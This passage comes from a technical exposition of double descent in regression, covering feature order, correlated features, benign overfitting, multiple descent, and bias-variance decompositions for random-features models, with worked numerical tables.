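| 14 | 1.36 | 0.08 |
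| 30 | 3.17 | 0.19 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite | infinite |
| 50 | 3.00 | 0.41 |
| 60 | 1.53 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Both columns start with the same empty model and end with the same full one. In the random order, the risk rises from the first feature, which reveals 0.01 of signal on average but adds about 0.03 of variance. After the threshold, the risk keeps falling until p = D because κ grows exactly in proportion to p. The signal gained from each new feature offsets what the fit loses on the others, so the two bias terms add up to r²(1 − n/D), here 0.6, at every p above n, while the variance falls.

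When features are added in random order, the risk is therefore lowest with either no features or all D of them. The full model is best if the SNR exceeds D/(D − n − 1), and predicting zero is best if the SNR is below that value. In this example the threshold is about 1.7 and the SNR is 25, so the full model is best.

In the prescient order, the best model has 14 features and about an eighth of the full model's excess risk. A second, much shallower minimum of 0.40 occurs near p = 53. The risk then climbs because the remaining features carry hardly any signal but still dilute the fit. An analyst who saw only the random-order curve would wrongly conclude that 100 features are best for these data.

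The realistic order depends on what the analyst knows. *Two models of double descent for weak features* associates the random order with image and speech recognition, where features are plentiful and individually too weak for anyone to pick out the good ones. Informed orders are realistic in scientific and medical work, where people choose measurements because they understand the subject. The risk averaged over random orders is a good guide to the risk for a particular random order only if no feature dominates. When one feature holds 61% of the signal, a random half of the features includes it half the time, and the risk depends heavily on whether it is included.

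The paper's second model replaces Gaussian features with the waves that Xu and colleagues also study, recorded at n of D positions without repeats. For p above n and no noise, the limiting excess risk with random order is

1 − n/D + (n/D)(D − p)/(p − n)

when the null risk is 1. This equals the Gaussian result in the same limit, so the second descent does not depend on the features being Gaussian.

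*Two models of double descent for weak features* does not treat the range p < n for waves. Xu and colleagues do, and they add noise. Without noise, they find that random order can produce a true first descent if the samples cover more than half of the positions. At n = 0.9D, for example, the excess risk falls from 1 to 0.6 at p = 0.6D, becomes infinite at p = 0.9D and falls to 0.1 at p = D. With noise, they suggest that the smaller model may become preferable as the noise grows. More precisely, their formulas imply that the full model has the lowest risk whenever the noise is weaker than the signal, and that predicting zero does whenever it is stronger. They also simulated a prescient order without noise and obtained a complete double descent curve.

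### Unseen signal in structured data

Xu and colleagues correct one step in the earlier proof, which assumed that any selection of waves and positions gives a matrix of full rank. With D = 4, two different waves can have the same values at two of the positions, so samples taken there cannot be used to distinguish them. Signal engineers call this aliasing, where a fast wave that matches a slow one at every sampled point looks like the slow one in the data. Such matches are too rare in random selections to change the limit.

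Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition*, extend the idea to regression in general. They calculate how the unseen signal affects the fitted coefficients instead of treating it as random noise. To do this, they multiply the pseudo-inverse of the recorded feature matrix by the matrix of the unrecorded features' values at the same samples. The resulting operator gives the amount of each missing feature that ends up in each fitted coefficient. When the operator is large, even a small unseen signal can distort the fit badly. Its size doesn't depend on the responses, so an analyst who can list the candidate features can find the model sizes at risk before measuring any responses. The other two parts of their decomposition correspond roughly to misspecification bias and ordinary bias.

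In one example, Transtrum and colleagues solve a differential equation by fitting sine waves at 32 evenly spaced points. The waves are orthogonal at those points and the operator never becomes large. The test error has no peak, and its minimum is exactly at the interpolation threshold. When they shift the points at random, a peak appears at the threshold and the best model is smaller.

They also predict the formation energy of platinum–copper alloys, using 600 training examples out of 2,346 possible arrangements of atoms. Each feature describes an interaction within a group of atoms. When features are added in random order, the test error follows the standard double descent curve and is lowest for the largest model. Specialists would add pairs of atoms before triplets and compact groups before extended ones, because they expect those interactions to be strongest. In that order, the curve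 has several peaks, at sizes where newly added features become linear combinations of earlier ones on the training examples. The threshold at 600 parameters has no visible effect on the curve. The best model is small and has a lower error than any model in random order. The contrast in *Two models of double descent for weak features* therefore also appears with realistic features that are far from independent.

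### The underfitting objection

If the order of features matters this much, the second descent may be due more to the small models being poor than to the large ones being good. Christensen (2024), in *Double Descent*, argues that the phenomenon "is really about under fitting, rather than over fitting", and that to see it "you need some dross among the sequence of models". In his account, the models with p below n can't represent the truth. They use what little they can represent, then overfit as p approaches n. The second descent comes when the sequence reaches models that approximate the truth well.

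He illustrates this with a simulation in which the true mean response is the sum of z⁴ − 2z² over 50 predictors z. He fits a constant, then adds all 50 linear terms, all 50 quadratic terms, and so on up to the fifth power. With 151 samples, the cubic model has just enough terms to fit the training data exactly. The table gives the average squared difference between the predictions and the true mean response at 101 test points.

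| Model | Parameters | Error with 151 samples | Error with 301 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 3,906 | 4,255 |
| Linear | 51 | 4,801 | 5,384 |
| Quadratic | 101 | 364 | 260 |
| Cubic | 151 | 82,361 | 484 |
| Quartic | 201 | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| Quintic | 251 | 59.8 | 6.6 |

The quartic model is the first that contains the true regression function. With 151 samples, it has more parameters than samples but still predicts far better than the quadratic model with 301 samples. The quintic model adds 50 unnecessary terms, and the error rises almost fivefold. Christensen concludes that fitting an appropriate model matters far more than having enough observations to fit it in the traditional way. He found the same pattern with 500 predictors.

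The cubic model's error at the peak also supports him. He averages over the noise while keeping the predictors fixed, and by that accounting about 97% of the error is bias and only about 3% comes from noise. Fixing the predictors also fixes the missing quartic terms, so his bias includes the effect that Hastie and colleagues call misspecification variance. At the peak, the fit mostly magnifies signal that the model has no terms for.

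The worked example with r² = 5 and σ² = 1 makes it easier to judge whether underfitting explains the whole curve. If the features recorded up to the threshold hold half of the signal, as they do when a = 1, and every later feature is useless, the excess risk past the threshold is 5 − 2.5/γ + 3.5/(γ − 1). It falls from infinity to 7.25 at γ = 2 and 5.54 at γ = 4, and approaches the null risk of 5 without going below it. When the later features are informative, the risk is 6.00 at γ = 2 and 4.67 at γ = 4.

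Adding more features is therefore enough to bring test error down from the peak, even if the new features are no better. In this example, a large model does need better features to beat the best small model, and Christensen is right about that. But his account cannot explain why the learning curve of a correctly specified model, which includes every relevant feature, also has a peak.

The objection is also weaker when nobody knows a better order. The small models in the random-order example are poor because they leave out most of the signal, and an analyst without prior knowledge cannot choose better ones in advance. Using all the features is then sensible if the SNR is high enough. It is a poor choice for the alloys, where the specialists' order leads to a smaller and more accurate model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise warns against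 taking double descent to mean that larger models always generalise better.

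## Correlated features and signals confined to a few directions

Features in real data are rarely independent. Flats with more floor area usually have more rooms and more windows, so these three features together give little information beyond the flat's size. The covariance matrix of the features describes such correlations. Its p eigenvectors are combinations of the features, or directions, that are uncorrelated with each other. Its eigenvalues s_1, s_2 and so on, in decreasing order, are the variances of the data along these directions. For the flats, size is a direction with a large variance, and the number of windows relative to size is a direction with a small variance.

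Below the interpolation threshold, correlations between features do not affect the risk of a correctly specified least-squares model, because replacing the features with uncorrelated combinations of them leaves the predictions unchanged. Hastie and colleagues give the same limiting risk, σ²γ/(1 − γ), for any covariance matrix whose eigenvalues stay away from zero.

Above the threshold, the minimum-norm solution depends on the scale of the features. A direction with a large variance can explain a response with a small coefficient, so the minimum-norm rule favours it. In the earlier example with features (1, 2) and response 5, the larger feature accounted for 4 of the 5. Whether this helps depends on where the signal lies. The covariance of the features and its alignment with β therefore play the role that p/n plays for independent features.

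### The general formula

Let β_i be the component of β along direction i. The signal in that direction is then s_i β_i², and these terms add up to the null risk. Minimum-norm least squares behaves as if it had a self-induced penalty μ, which is the solution of

Σ s_i/(s_i + μ) = n

where the sum runs over all p directions. With D = Σ (s_i/(s_i + μ))², the two parts of the excess risk above the threshold are

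bias = Σ s_i β_i² (μ/(s_i + μ))² / (1 − D/n)

variance = σ² D/(n − D)

Hastie and colleagues derive these formulas in a different notation. The version here follows Cheng and Montanari (2024), in *Dimension free ridge regression*.

On average, the fit recovers a share s_i/(s_i + μ) of β_i. This share is close to 1 for directions with variance far above μ and close to 0 for those with variance far below it. μ takes the value that makes the shares add up to n, because n samples can determine only n coefficients' worth of information. The fit misses the remaining share, μ/(s_i + μ), so the numerator of the bias is the missed signal. D measures how much of the noise in the training responses reaches the predictions.

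The denominators come from a feedback effect. Signal that the fit misses in one direction disturbs its estimates in all the others, just as unrecorded features do. Cheng and Montanari describe an equivalent problem in which someone measures each direction separately, with a noise variance of σ² plus the excess risk itself, divided by n. This gives

excess risk = missed signal + (σ² + excess risk) × D/n

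and solving for the excess risk gives the sum of the two formulas. When D is close to n, the feedback is strong and the risk is large.

If all variances equal 1, then μ = γ − 1 and D = n/γ, and the formulas reduce to those for independent features.

Hastie and colleagues prove that the formulas hold approximately for finite n and p, with an error that shrinks as n grows, provided p/n stays away from 1. That error could still exceed the risk when the risk is very small. Cheng and Montanari bound the error as a proportion of the risk, and their result also covers infinitely many features.

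### Many noisy readings of a few hidden variables

In the latent-variable model of Hastie and colleagues, the response depends on d hidden variables z, which are independent with unit variance:

y = θ·z + ξ

Nobody observes z. The analyst records p features, each of which is a combination of the hidden variables plus its own independent noise of unit variance:

x_j = w_j·z + u_j

The weight vectors w_j have length 1 and together give all hidden variables equal weight. The features of a flat, for example, might be many imperfect measurements of its size, quality and location.

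The covariance matrix then has d directions with variance 1 + p/d and p − d directions with variance 1. The coefficient vector of the best linear predictor lies entirely in the d high-variance directions. Adding features increases the variance in those directions, because each new feature is another measurement of the same hidden variables.

Hastie and colleagues simulated this model with 20 hidden variables and a signal strength of 1, averaging each point over 100 repetitions. In one set of simulations they varied the sample size with no response noise, and in another they varied the response noise with 400 samples. The averages followed the formula, and past the threshold, adding features only lowered the risk. The table shows the formula's values for 400 samples and no response noise. The unavoidable error is the error of the best linear predictor that uses the recorded features.

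| Features p | Unavoidable error | Bias | Variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.0323 | 0.0008 | 0.0660 | 0.0991 |
| 1,000 | 0.0196 | 0.0015 | 0.0140 | 0.0351 |
| 4,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0023 | 0.0008 | 0.0081 |
| 20,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.0036 |

The best model below the threshold has 190 features and a test error of 0.18, fifty times that of the largest model in the table.

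The unavoidable error falls as features are added because averaging many noisy readings of a hidden variable cancels most of the noise. With p features, even the best predictor misses a fraction 1/(1 + p/20) of the signal, which is 3% for 600 features and 0.1% for 20,000. The variance falls partly for the same reason, since the part of z that cannot be predicted from the features acts as noise in the fit.

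The bias rises only slightly. With independent features, the growing self-induced penalty eventually removes almost all of the signal, but here the variance of the strong directions grows along with the penalty. With 4,000 features, μ is 9.4 and each strong direction has variance 201, so the fit misses only 4.5% of each coefficient.

As p grows, the fit approaches a ridge regression on the hidden variables themselves. Its penalty is d/n, or 0.05 in this example, so a method that fits the training data exactly ends up equivalent to one that does not. (Hastie and colleagues also find that an explicit ridge penalty becomes unnecessary in this limit.)

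These results depend on how well the signal aligns with the strong directions. If we keep the same 4,000 features and 400 samples but spread β evenly over all 4,000 directions, half of the signal is in weak directions, where the fit recovers less than a tenth of each coefficient. The bias rises from 0.2% of the signal to 47%. Hastie and colleagues find that evenly spread coefficients generally produce risk curves like those for independent features.

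### When fitting the noise is harmless

In the latent-variable model, the many weak directions let the model fit the training data exactly with little harm to its predictions. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out the general conditions for this. Overfitting is benign if a model fits noisy training data perfectly and its excess risk still approaches zero as the sample size grows.

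Suppose there are 100 samples, five strong directions with variance 1 that contain the whole signal, and N weak directions with equal variances that add up to 1. The general formula gives the following variances.

| Weak directions N | Variance of the fit |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.16σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.062σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.052σ² |

Ordinary least squares on the five strong directions alone has a variance of 0.053σ², so with 100,000 weak directions, fitting the noise exactly adds no variance. The bias is at most about a ten-thousandth of the signal in every row.

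The weak directions let the fit reproduce the training noise with little effect on new predictions. To reproduce the noise in one training response, the fit adds a multiple of that sample's weak coordinates to b. The squared length of those coordinates is about 1, so a multiple about equal to the noise is enough. A new sample's weak coordinates are unrelated, and their dot product with the training sample's is typically about 1/√N in size, or 0.01 for N = 10,000. One hundred such corrections change the new prediction by a random amount with variance of about 100σ²/N, or 0.01σ². The rest of the variance comes from estimating the five strong coefficients.

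Bartlett and colleagues state the general condition with two effective ranks, which count the directions that remain after the first k. The first, r_k, is the sum of the remaining variances divided by the largest of them. The second, R_k, is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. Both equal N if there are N remaining directions with equal variances, and both are smaller if a few directions dominate. (*r_0* is the usual effective rank in statistics, as *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) points out.) Let k be the smallest number for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. These k directions are the strong ones. Overfitting is benign if, as n grows,

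- k/n tends to zero, so there are far more samples than strong directions;
- n/R_k tends to zero, so there are far more weak directions than samples;
- r_0/n tends to zero, so the total variance is small compared with n times the largest variance.

The first two conditions control the variance, which is of order σ²(k/n + n/R_k), and the third controls the bias. In the example with 10,000 weak directions, the variance expression gives 0.06σ², close to the 0.062σ² in the table.

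Each condition can fail separately. With only 200 weak directions, the variance is nineteen times that of the five-feature fit, because new samples share too many of their weak coordinates with the training samples. With 10,000 weak directions whose variances add up to 100 instead of 1, the weak directions still absorb the noise, but they also absorb the signal. The self-induced penalty rises to about 1, the fit recovers only half of every strong coefficient, and the bias is 26% of the signal.

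The variances may also decrease too smoothly to separate strong directions from weak ones. Suppose there are infinitely many directions and s_i is proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1 so that the total variance is finite. The general formula then gives a variance term in the test error that approaches (a − 1)σ² as n grows. With a = 2, fitting the noise adds σ² to the test error however many samples there are. This extra error vanishes only as a approaches 1. The result fits the finding of Bartlett and colleagues that benign overfitting requires much more special conditions when the number of dimensions is infinite than when it is finite but grows faster than n.

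Even when all three conditions hold, any signal in the weak directions is lost. An analyst who knows which directions are weak and irrelevant may predict better by removing them. *Data coarse graining can improve model performance* finds that, in ridge regression, removing weakly relevant features can improve predictions, although it can never add information.

The opposite strategy is to add weak features on purpose. Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2021), in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, studied a problem with 1.5 strong features per sample and added features of pure noise. These noise features acted as a ridge penalty, so adding more of them and tuning their variance made minimum-norm least squares approach the risk of the best ridge regression on the strong features alone.

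Most of this theory concerns fits with the smallest sum of squared coefficients and might not apply to other norms. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that, for fits with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, benign overfitting can depend on whether the features are Gaussian.

### A second peak from strong and weak directions

The same division into strong and weak directions can produce a second peak. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) simulated learning curves with 30 independent Gaussian features, 15 with variance 10 and 15 with variance 1. The true coefficients are 0.1 on one strong feature, 1 on one weak feature and zero elsewhere, and σ is 0.5. Averaged over 5,000 trials, the test error of unregularised regression peaks near 15 samples and again at 30.

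The general formula is only approximate for so few features, but it shows where the first peak comes from.

| Samples n | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.09 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 0.23 | 1.79 |
| 15 | 1.60 | 0.43 | 2.03 |
| 22 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.86 |
| 28 | 0.23 | 3.68 | 3.91 |
| 30 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Ten elevenths of the signal is in a weak direction, but the minimum-norm rule fits the responses mainly with the strong directions. The weak signal acts as noise in that part of the fit. At 15 samples there are as many strong directions as samples, so the fit to the strong directions is at its own interpolation threshold and amplifies this noise. With more samples, the fit must also use the weak directions and begins to recover the signal there.

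The first peak stays finite because the weak directions also act as a small ridge penalty on the strong ones. Its height depends on the gap between them. If there are equal numbers of strong and weak directions, with variances s and w, the variance at the first peak is

σ²(s + w)/(2√(sw))

This is 1.7σ² when s/w is 10, 5σ² when it is 100, and 50σ² when it is 10,000.

The first peak also depends on where the signal lies. If we keep the noise the same but spread the coefficients evenly over all 30 features, with nearly the same total length (1 instead of about 1.005), the excess risk falls from 2.90 at 10 samples to 2.02 at 15 and 1.55 at 20. The first peak disappears, leaving only the one at 30 samples.

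Richards and colleagues derive this pattern for large numbers of strong and weak features. An additional peak can appear where the number of samples equals the number of strong features. It appears in the bias if the weak features have the larger coefficients, and in the variance if the strong features have much larger variances than the weak ones. They call the problem "hard" when the weak features have the larger coefficients. Their simulations with 256 features agree with their formula.

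More groups of directions can produce more peaks. *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* (2022) shows that groups with well-separated variances can generate any number of descents, even without noise, and gives the exact curves for three and four groups. It also shows several peaks in test error during training.

### Curves with peaks in chosen places

These peaks appear as samples are added. In *Multiple Descent*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) show that peaks can also be designed into the curve of risk against model size. They add features to a linear regression one at a time, with the sample size fixed, and choose each new feature's distribution to raise or lower the risk. This lets them produce any number of peaks and choose where they occur. Earlier work had found several peaks in an upper bound on the risk, but Chen and colleagues point out that this did not prove the risk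 itself has several peaks, because it could lie well below the bound.

An example with only variance gaps shows how such a design can work. Suppose there are 100 samples and all features are independent. The first 200 features have variance 1, so the risk peaks at p = 100, and by p = 200 the noise contributes only σ². We then add features with variance 1,000,000. The minimum-norm rule uses them almost exclusively, and the 200 old features become weak directions. At p = 300 there are 100 new features for 100 samples, and the variance of the fit is about 350σ². At p = 400 it falls back to about σ². Another 200 features with a still larger variance would produce a third peak at p = 500.

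Chen and colleagues conclude that neither the U-shaped curve nor double descent is an intrinsic property of a family of models. Their construction supports this, since the fitting rule and the sample size stay fixed. But it requires adding features in a particular order, with carefully chosen distributions, so it does not show how often real data produce such curves.

### Peaks from zeros in the data

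In July 2026, *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* gave a rule for locating peaks that come from the structure of the data. It applies when different samples vary along different directions, as in a dataset of flats and houses where garden size is zero for every flat. The rule needs only a table showing which samples have zero variance along which directions, because the sizes of the nonzero variances do not affect where the peaks are.

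To find the peaks, we pair directions with samples that vary along them, using each direction and each sample at most once and making as many pairs as possible. There are usually several ways to do this, and the fit can be biased only along directions that at least one of them leaves out. We then remove all of those directions and every sample that varies along any of them. The variance becomes infinite if the remaining table of samples and directions contains some number q of directions along which only q samples vary. Such a block is a smaller regression problem at its own interpolation threshold. If every sample varies along every direction, the only possible block is the whole table, so the only peak is at p = n.

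One simulation in the paper has two groups of n/2 samples. 45% of the directions belong only to the first group, 10% are common to both, and a varying share belongs only to the second. If that share is 10%, the rule predicts two peaks. The first is at p/n = 1.11, where the first group's own block has n/2 directions. The second is at p/n = 2.5. By then the first group has too few samples even for its own block, so the second group's n/2 samples alone must determine n/2 directions, made up of its own 10% and the shared 10%. There is no peak at p = n. As the second group's share rises, its peak moves towards the first and merges with it, as predicted. The results were almost the same with heavy-tailed features that fall outside the theorem's assumptions.

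The paper conjectures that if no variance is exactly zero, the risk grows without limit only at p = n, however much the groups differ. A simulation with three groups, whose variances along different directions were 1 and 0.1, had a single peak there. The two peaks of Nakkiran and colleagues, whose 30 features all have positive variances, are consistent with the conjecture because the one at 15 samples is finite. It would become infinite only if the weak variances fell to zero relative to the strong ones. How the rule changes when very small variances replace the zeros is an open problem.

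### Designed peaks and natural data

Small variances are more common in real data than exact zeros, and they often decrease gradually, which does not favour extra peaks. If the variances are proportional to 1/i^a, for example, the variance of the fit levels off without further peaks as samples are added, because no group of directions stands out from the next. Extra peaks like those in the 30-feature example need a gap in the variances and signal or noise strong enough to reveal it.

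The most realistic test in the zero-pattern paper creates such a gap artificially. It combines 9,920 real gene-expression profiles with the same number generated by a neural network. The network's last hidden layer has 1,024 units, so its output can vary along at most 1,024 directions, whereas the leading 2,000 directions of the real data cover only about 90% of the variance. With 6,144 features, the test error averaged over 60 random training sets at each sample size had two distinct peaks. However, the responses were simulated from evenly spread coefficients, so the experiment tests realistic features but not a realistic signal. The data also do not meet the theorem's assumptions exactly.

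But people create such structure in practice when they add synthetic data or altered copies of their samples. Another simulation in the same paper used five copies of each of 100 samples, with the features shuffled within small blocks. Ordinary regression on the original samples had one peak, while regression on the copies had several. The curve for the platinum–copper alloys also had several peaks in the specialists' order. Multiple descent can therefore occur outside designed examples, but these few cases don't show how common it is.

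Predicting the error on a given dataset is a stricter test of the theory. *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* argues that a definitive theory should pass this test on real data. It explains the error of kernel regression, a nonlinear relative of ridge regression, by the same two ingredients as the general formula, covariance and alignment. The covariance is easier to estimate because it requires only the features. The alignment depends on the unknown β, and in the examples above it determined whether 4,000 features recovered nearly all of the signal or about half, and whether a learning curve had one peak or two.

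## Random features and what counts as a parameter

In the linear models so far, a larger model needs more recorded features, so the data change along with the model. Random-features regression removes this link. The analyst keeps the same d recorded inputs x and computes p new features from them:

z_a = φ(w_a·x/√d) for a = 1, …, p

Each w_a is a list of d random weights, and φ is a fixed nonlinear activation function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Minimum-norm least squares then fits the response to the p new features. This is a neural network with one hidden layer of p units in which training changes only the output weights. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed the method in 2008 as a way to approximate kernel regression with less computation.

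### How a missing part of the signal raises the bias

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the test error of this model in the limit where p, n and d grow in fixed proportions. In this limit, the error depends on p/d, n/d, the SNR, the ridge penalty and one number describing the activation.

That number comes from splitting the activation into a constant, a linear part and a curved remainder. For the ReLU and a standard Gaussian argument t, the split is

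φ(t) = 0.40 + 0.50t + 0.30u

where u has mean zero and unit variance and is uncorrelated with t. Although u is a function of t, Mei and Montanari show that the limiting test error is the same as if u were independent random noise in every feature. Each random feature is then a noisy reading of the d inputs, much like the features in the latent-variable model. The number that matters is s, the squared weight of the linear part divided by that of the remainder. For the ReLU it is 2.75.

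Suppose that the response is a linear function of the inputs with signal strength 1. A combination of random features has to reproduce this function and also cancel the curved remainders, which a limited number of features can't do exactly. Let U(m) be the share of the signal that the best combination of m features misses, even with unlimited data. It solves

U = 1/(1 + s(m/d)/(1 + sU))

With 100 inputs and the ReLU, the missing share is 0.45 for 100 features, 0.14 for 300 and 0.04 for 1,000.

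Mei and Montanari's full formula is long, but as the ridge penalty goes to zero it simplifies. The excess risk is

U(p) + [U(p) + σ²] × γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1, and

R + [U(n) + σ²]/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1,

where γ = p/n and R is the excess risk of an infinitely wide model. (They take the penalty to zero after the other limits, and conjecture that minimum-norm least squares gives the same result.) The first line is the formula for a linear model with omitted features, with U(p) in place of the unseen signal. Here no input is missing from the data, but the part of the target that the features cannot express still acts as noise, and the fit amplifies it near the threshold.

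The wide limit R is the excess risk of a ridge regression on the d original inputs. The curved remainders supply the penalty, which Mei and Montanari call "self-induced" regularisation. With q = (1 − U(n))² d/n,

R = [U(n)² + σ²q]/(1 − q)

The table gives the values for 100 inputs, 300 samples and the ReLU, with σ² = 0.5. As before, bias and variance are defined by averaging over the noise with the training inputs and the first layer fixed, so the bias column is also the excess risk without noise.

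| Features p | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 150 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 270 | 1.63 | 4.50 | 6.13 |
| 300 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 330 | 1.48 | 5.16 | 6.64 |
| 600 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 3,000 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| no limit | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

This is a complete double descent curve. Below the threshold, the lowest excess risk is 0.90, at about 70 features, while the infinitely wide model's excess risk is about a fifth of that. At 270 features, the best combination of features misses 16% of the signal, but the fitted model's bias is ten times that share, which is worse than predicting zero. The peak therefore appears even without noise. Mei and Montanari simulated the noiseless case with the same ratio of samples to inputs, averaging 20 runs at each point, and their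 results closely matched the theory.

Mei and Montanari also prove that bias and variance both fall steadily past the threshold, whereas the bias rises in the correctly specified linear model. They describe their model as the first natural and solvable one in which very large models predict best without a specially chosen pattern of omitted features. The advantage of very large models depends on having enough signal. With three samples per input, predicting zero is best under their formula if the SNR is below about a third.

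In this limit, the model learns nothing of any nonlinear part of the target, and that part acts as extra noise. Mei and Montanari checked this with 100 inputs and 300 samples for three targets. The first was a single input x₁ plus noise of variance 0.5. The other two replaced the noise with a nonlinear term of the same variance, either (x₁² − 1)/2 or x₁x₂/√2. All three had almost the same test error at every width. Fitting quadratic terms would take on the order of d² features, so proportional asymptotics describe a wide network that still learns only a linear function.

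### Which source of randomness causes the peak

Mei and Montanari's bias still depends on two random choices, the training inputs and the first layer. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, average over these as well as the noise, which gives a smaller bias and a larger variance. They then divide the variance among its sources as in a classical analysis of variance. To find the first layer's own share, for example, they average the predictions over all training sets for each first layer and measure how much these averages vary from one first layer to another. The joint share of two sources is the variance they produce together beyond their separate shares.

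In the example above without noise, their formulas give the following split.

| Features p | Bias | Sampling alone | First layer alone | Both jointly | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.096 | 0.018 | 0.214 | 0.292 | 0.620 |
| 270 | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.137 | 1.461 | 1.632 |
| 300 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.124 | infinite | infinite |
| 330 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.109 | 1.339 | 1.476 |
| 600 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.092 | 0.173 |
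| 3,000 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.044 |

Only the joint share diverges. Adlam and Pennington prove this in general, and they also prove that the bias, as they define it, never rises with width. Label noise adds a second divergent term, which involves all three sources. At 330 features that term is 10σ², while noise and sampling without the first layer contribute 0.32σ². Label noise therefore makes the peak higher but isn't necessary for it.

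The joint share comes from directions with very little spread, which also cause the peak in linear models. These directions depend jointly on the first layer and the samples. If either changes, the large error moves to a different direction, so errors from different first layers largely cancel when averaged.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) reach apparently different conclusions about the same model in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*. They attribute the peak to label noise and to the initialisation of the first layer, and find that the sampling variance stays finite. They remove the variance due to noise first, then that due to the first layer for a given training set, and finally that due to sampling. This order assigns all the variance from the interaction between the first layer and sampling to the first layer. At 330 features, the initialisation variance is then 1.448 and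 the sampling variance 0.007. Reversing the last two steps would give 0.109 for initialisation and 1.346 for sampling. Mei and Montanari count all of these terms as bias.

The total test error is the same in every case, so these papers differ in how they label its parts. Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, show how to recover such sequential splits from the symmetric one and show that the order matters. They also find that the joint share dominates at the threshold in a network with a linear activation, where the first layer keeps only 80% of the input directions. Losing some of the signal in the first layer is therefore enough, even without a nonlinear activation.

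The symmetric split is the most useful of these because it gives the effect of averaging directly. If K models with different first layers fit the same training set, averaging their predictions divides both the first layer's own share and the joint share by K, and leaves the bias and the sampling share unchanged. Averaging ten models with 330 features each reduces the excess risk without noise from 1.48 to 0.17. Averaging an unlimited number reduces it to 0.028, the value for a single infinitely wide model. d'Ascoli and colleagues obtain the same equivalence past the threshold. Averaging over independent training sets would also remove the peak, but pooling those sets would usually give better predictions.

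One wide model is often better than several narrow ones with the same total number of features. A single model with 3,300 features has an excess risk of 0.04, compared with 0.17 for the ten smaller models. Near the threshold, averaging narrow models can be better, as d'Ascoli and colleagues point out. With 300 samples, doubling the width of a 150-feature model puts it exactly at the peak, whereas averaging two 150-feature models reduces the excess risk from 0.62 to 0.37.

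### Two peaks on one learning curve

With p random features of d inputs, test error might peak at either of two sample sizes, n = d and n = p. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, show that one learning curve can have both peaks. The name "triple descent" is slightly misleading, because the error usually does not fall before the first peak.

The first peak comes from the linear parts of the features, which vary along at most d directions however many features there are. With a purely linear activation, the model is a linear regression on d inputs, and its interpolation threshold is at n = d. With a nonlinear activation, the nonlinear parts of the features add weaker variation along the other directions. The model can then fit the data exactly until n exceeds p, and the second peak appears at n = p. At n = d, the nonlinear parts act as a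 ridge penalty on the linear part, which keeps the first peak finite.

The next table shows excess risks from Mei and Montanari's formula for ten features per input, a signal strength of 1 and σ² = 5, so the SNR is 0.2. The hyperbolic tangent is nearly linear for small arguments, and its linear part accounts for about 92% of its variance.

| Samples per input n/d | Hyperbolic tangent | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
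| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 10 | infinite | infinite |
| 20 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The ReLU's stronger curvature suppresses the first peak completely. The tangent's first peak is about seven times the null risk, but it also depends on heavy noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, d'Ascoli and colleagues find no separate peak.

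Averaging also affects the two peaks differently. At n = d, averaging over an unlimited number of first layers reduces the excess risk only from 7.0 to 6.4, because nearly all of the tangent's variance comes from noise and sampling. At n = p, it reduces the risk from infinity to 0.5. A small explicit penalty also helps less at n = d, because the remainders already penalise the linear part.

This is close to the earlier example with 15 strong and 15 weak features, where the weak ones softened the first peak. d'Ascoli and colleagues distinguish their case because their inputs all have the same variance, and the activation creates the strong and weak directions. They also found both peaks when the inputs were images of handwritten digits reduced to 100 pixels, although they still added strong noise to the responses.

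### Experiments with images and decision trees

The experiments that made double descent widely known also used random features. Belkin and colleagues trained random Fourier features, which are waves with random frequencies and directions, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They coded the digit classes as numbers and fitted them by minimum-norm least squares. As they added features, the test error fell, rose to a peak at 10,000 features, and then fell below its earlier minimum. At the peak, the model could not classify digits at all. The kernel machine, which is the limit of infinitely many features, had the lowest error.

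They found the same pattern with 10,000 training samples from other datasets of photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts. Each result comes from a single run, because repeated runs had been highly consistent. The coefficient norm also peaked at the threshold. In a separate illustration with ten data points on a line, 40 random ReLU features gave a jagged fit with a scaled norm of about 695, while 4,000 features gave a much smoother fit with a scaled norm of about 159.

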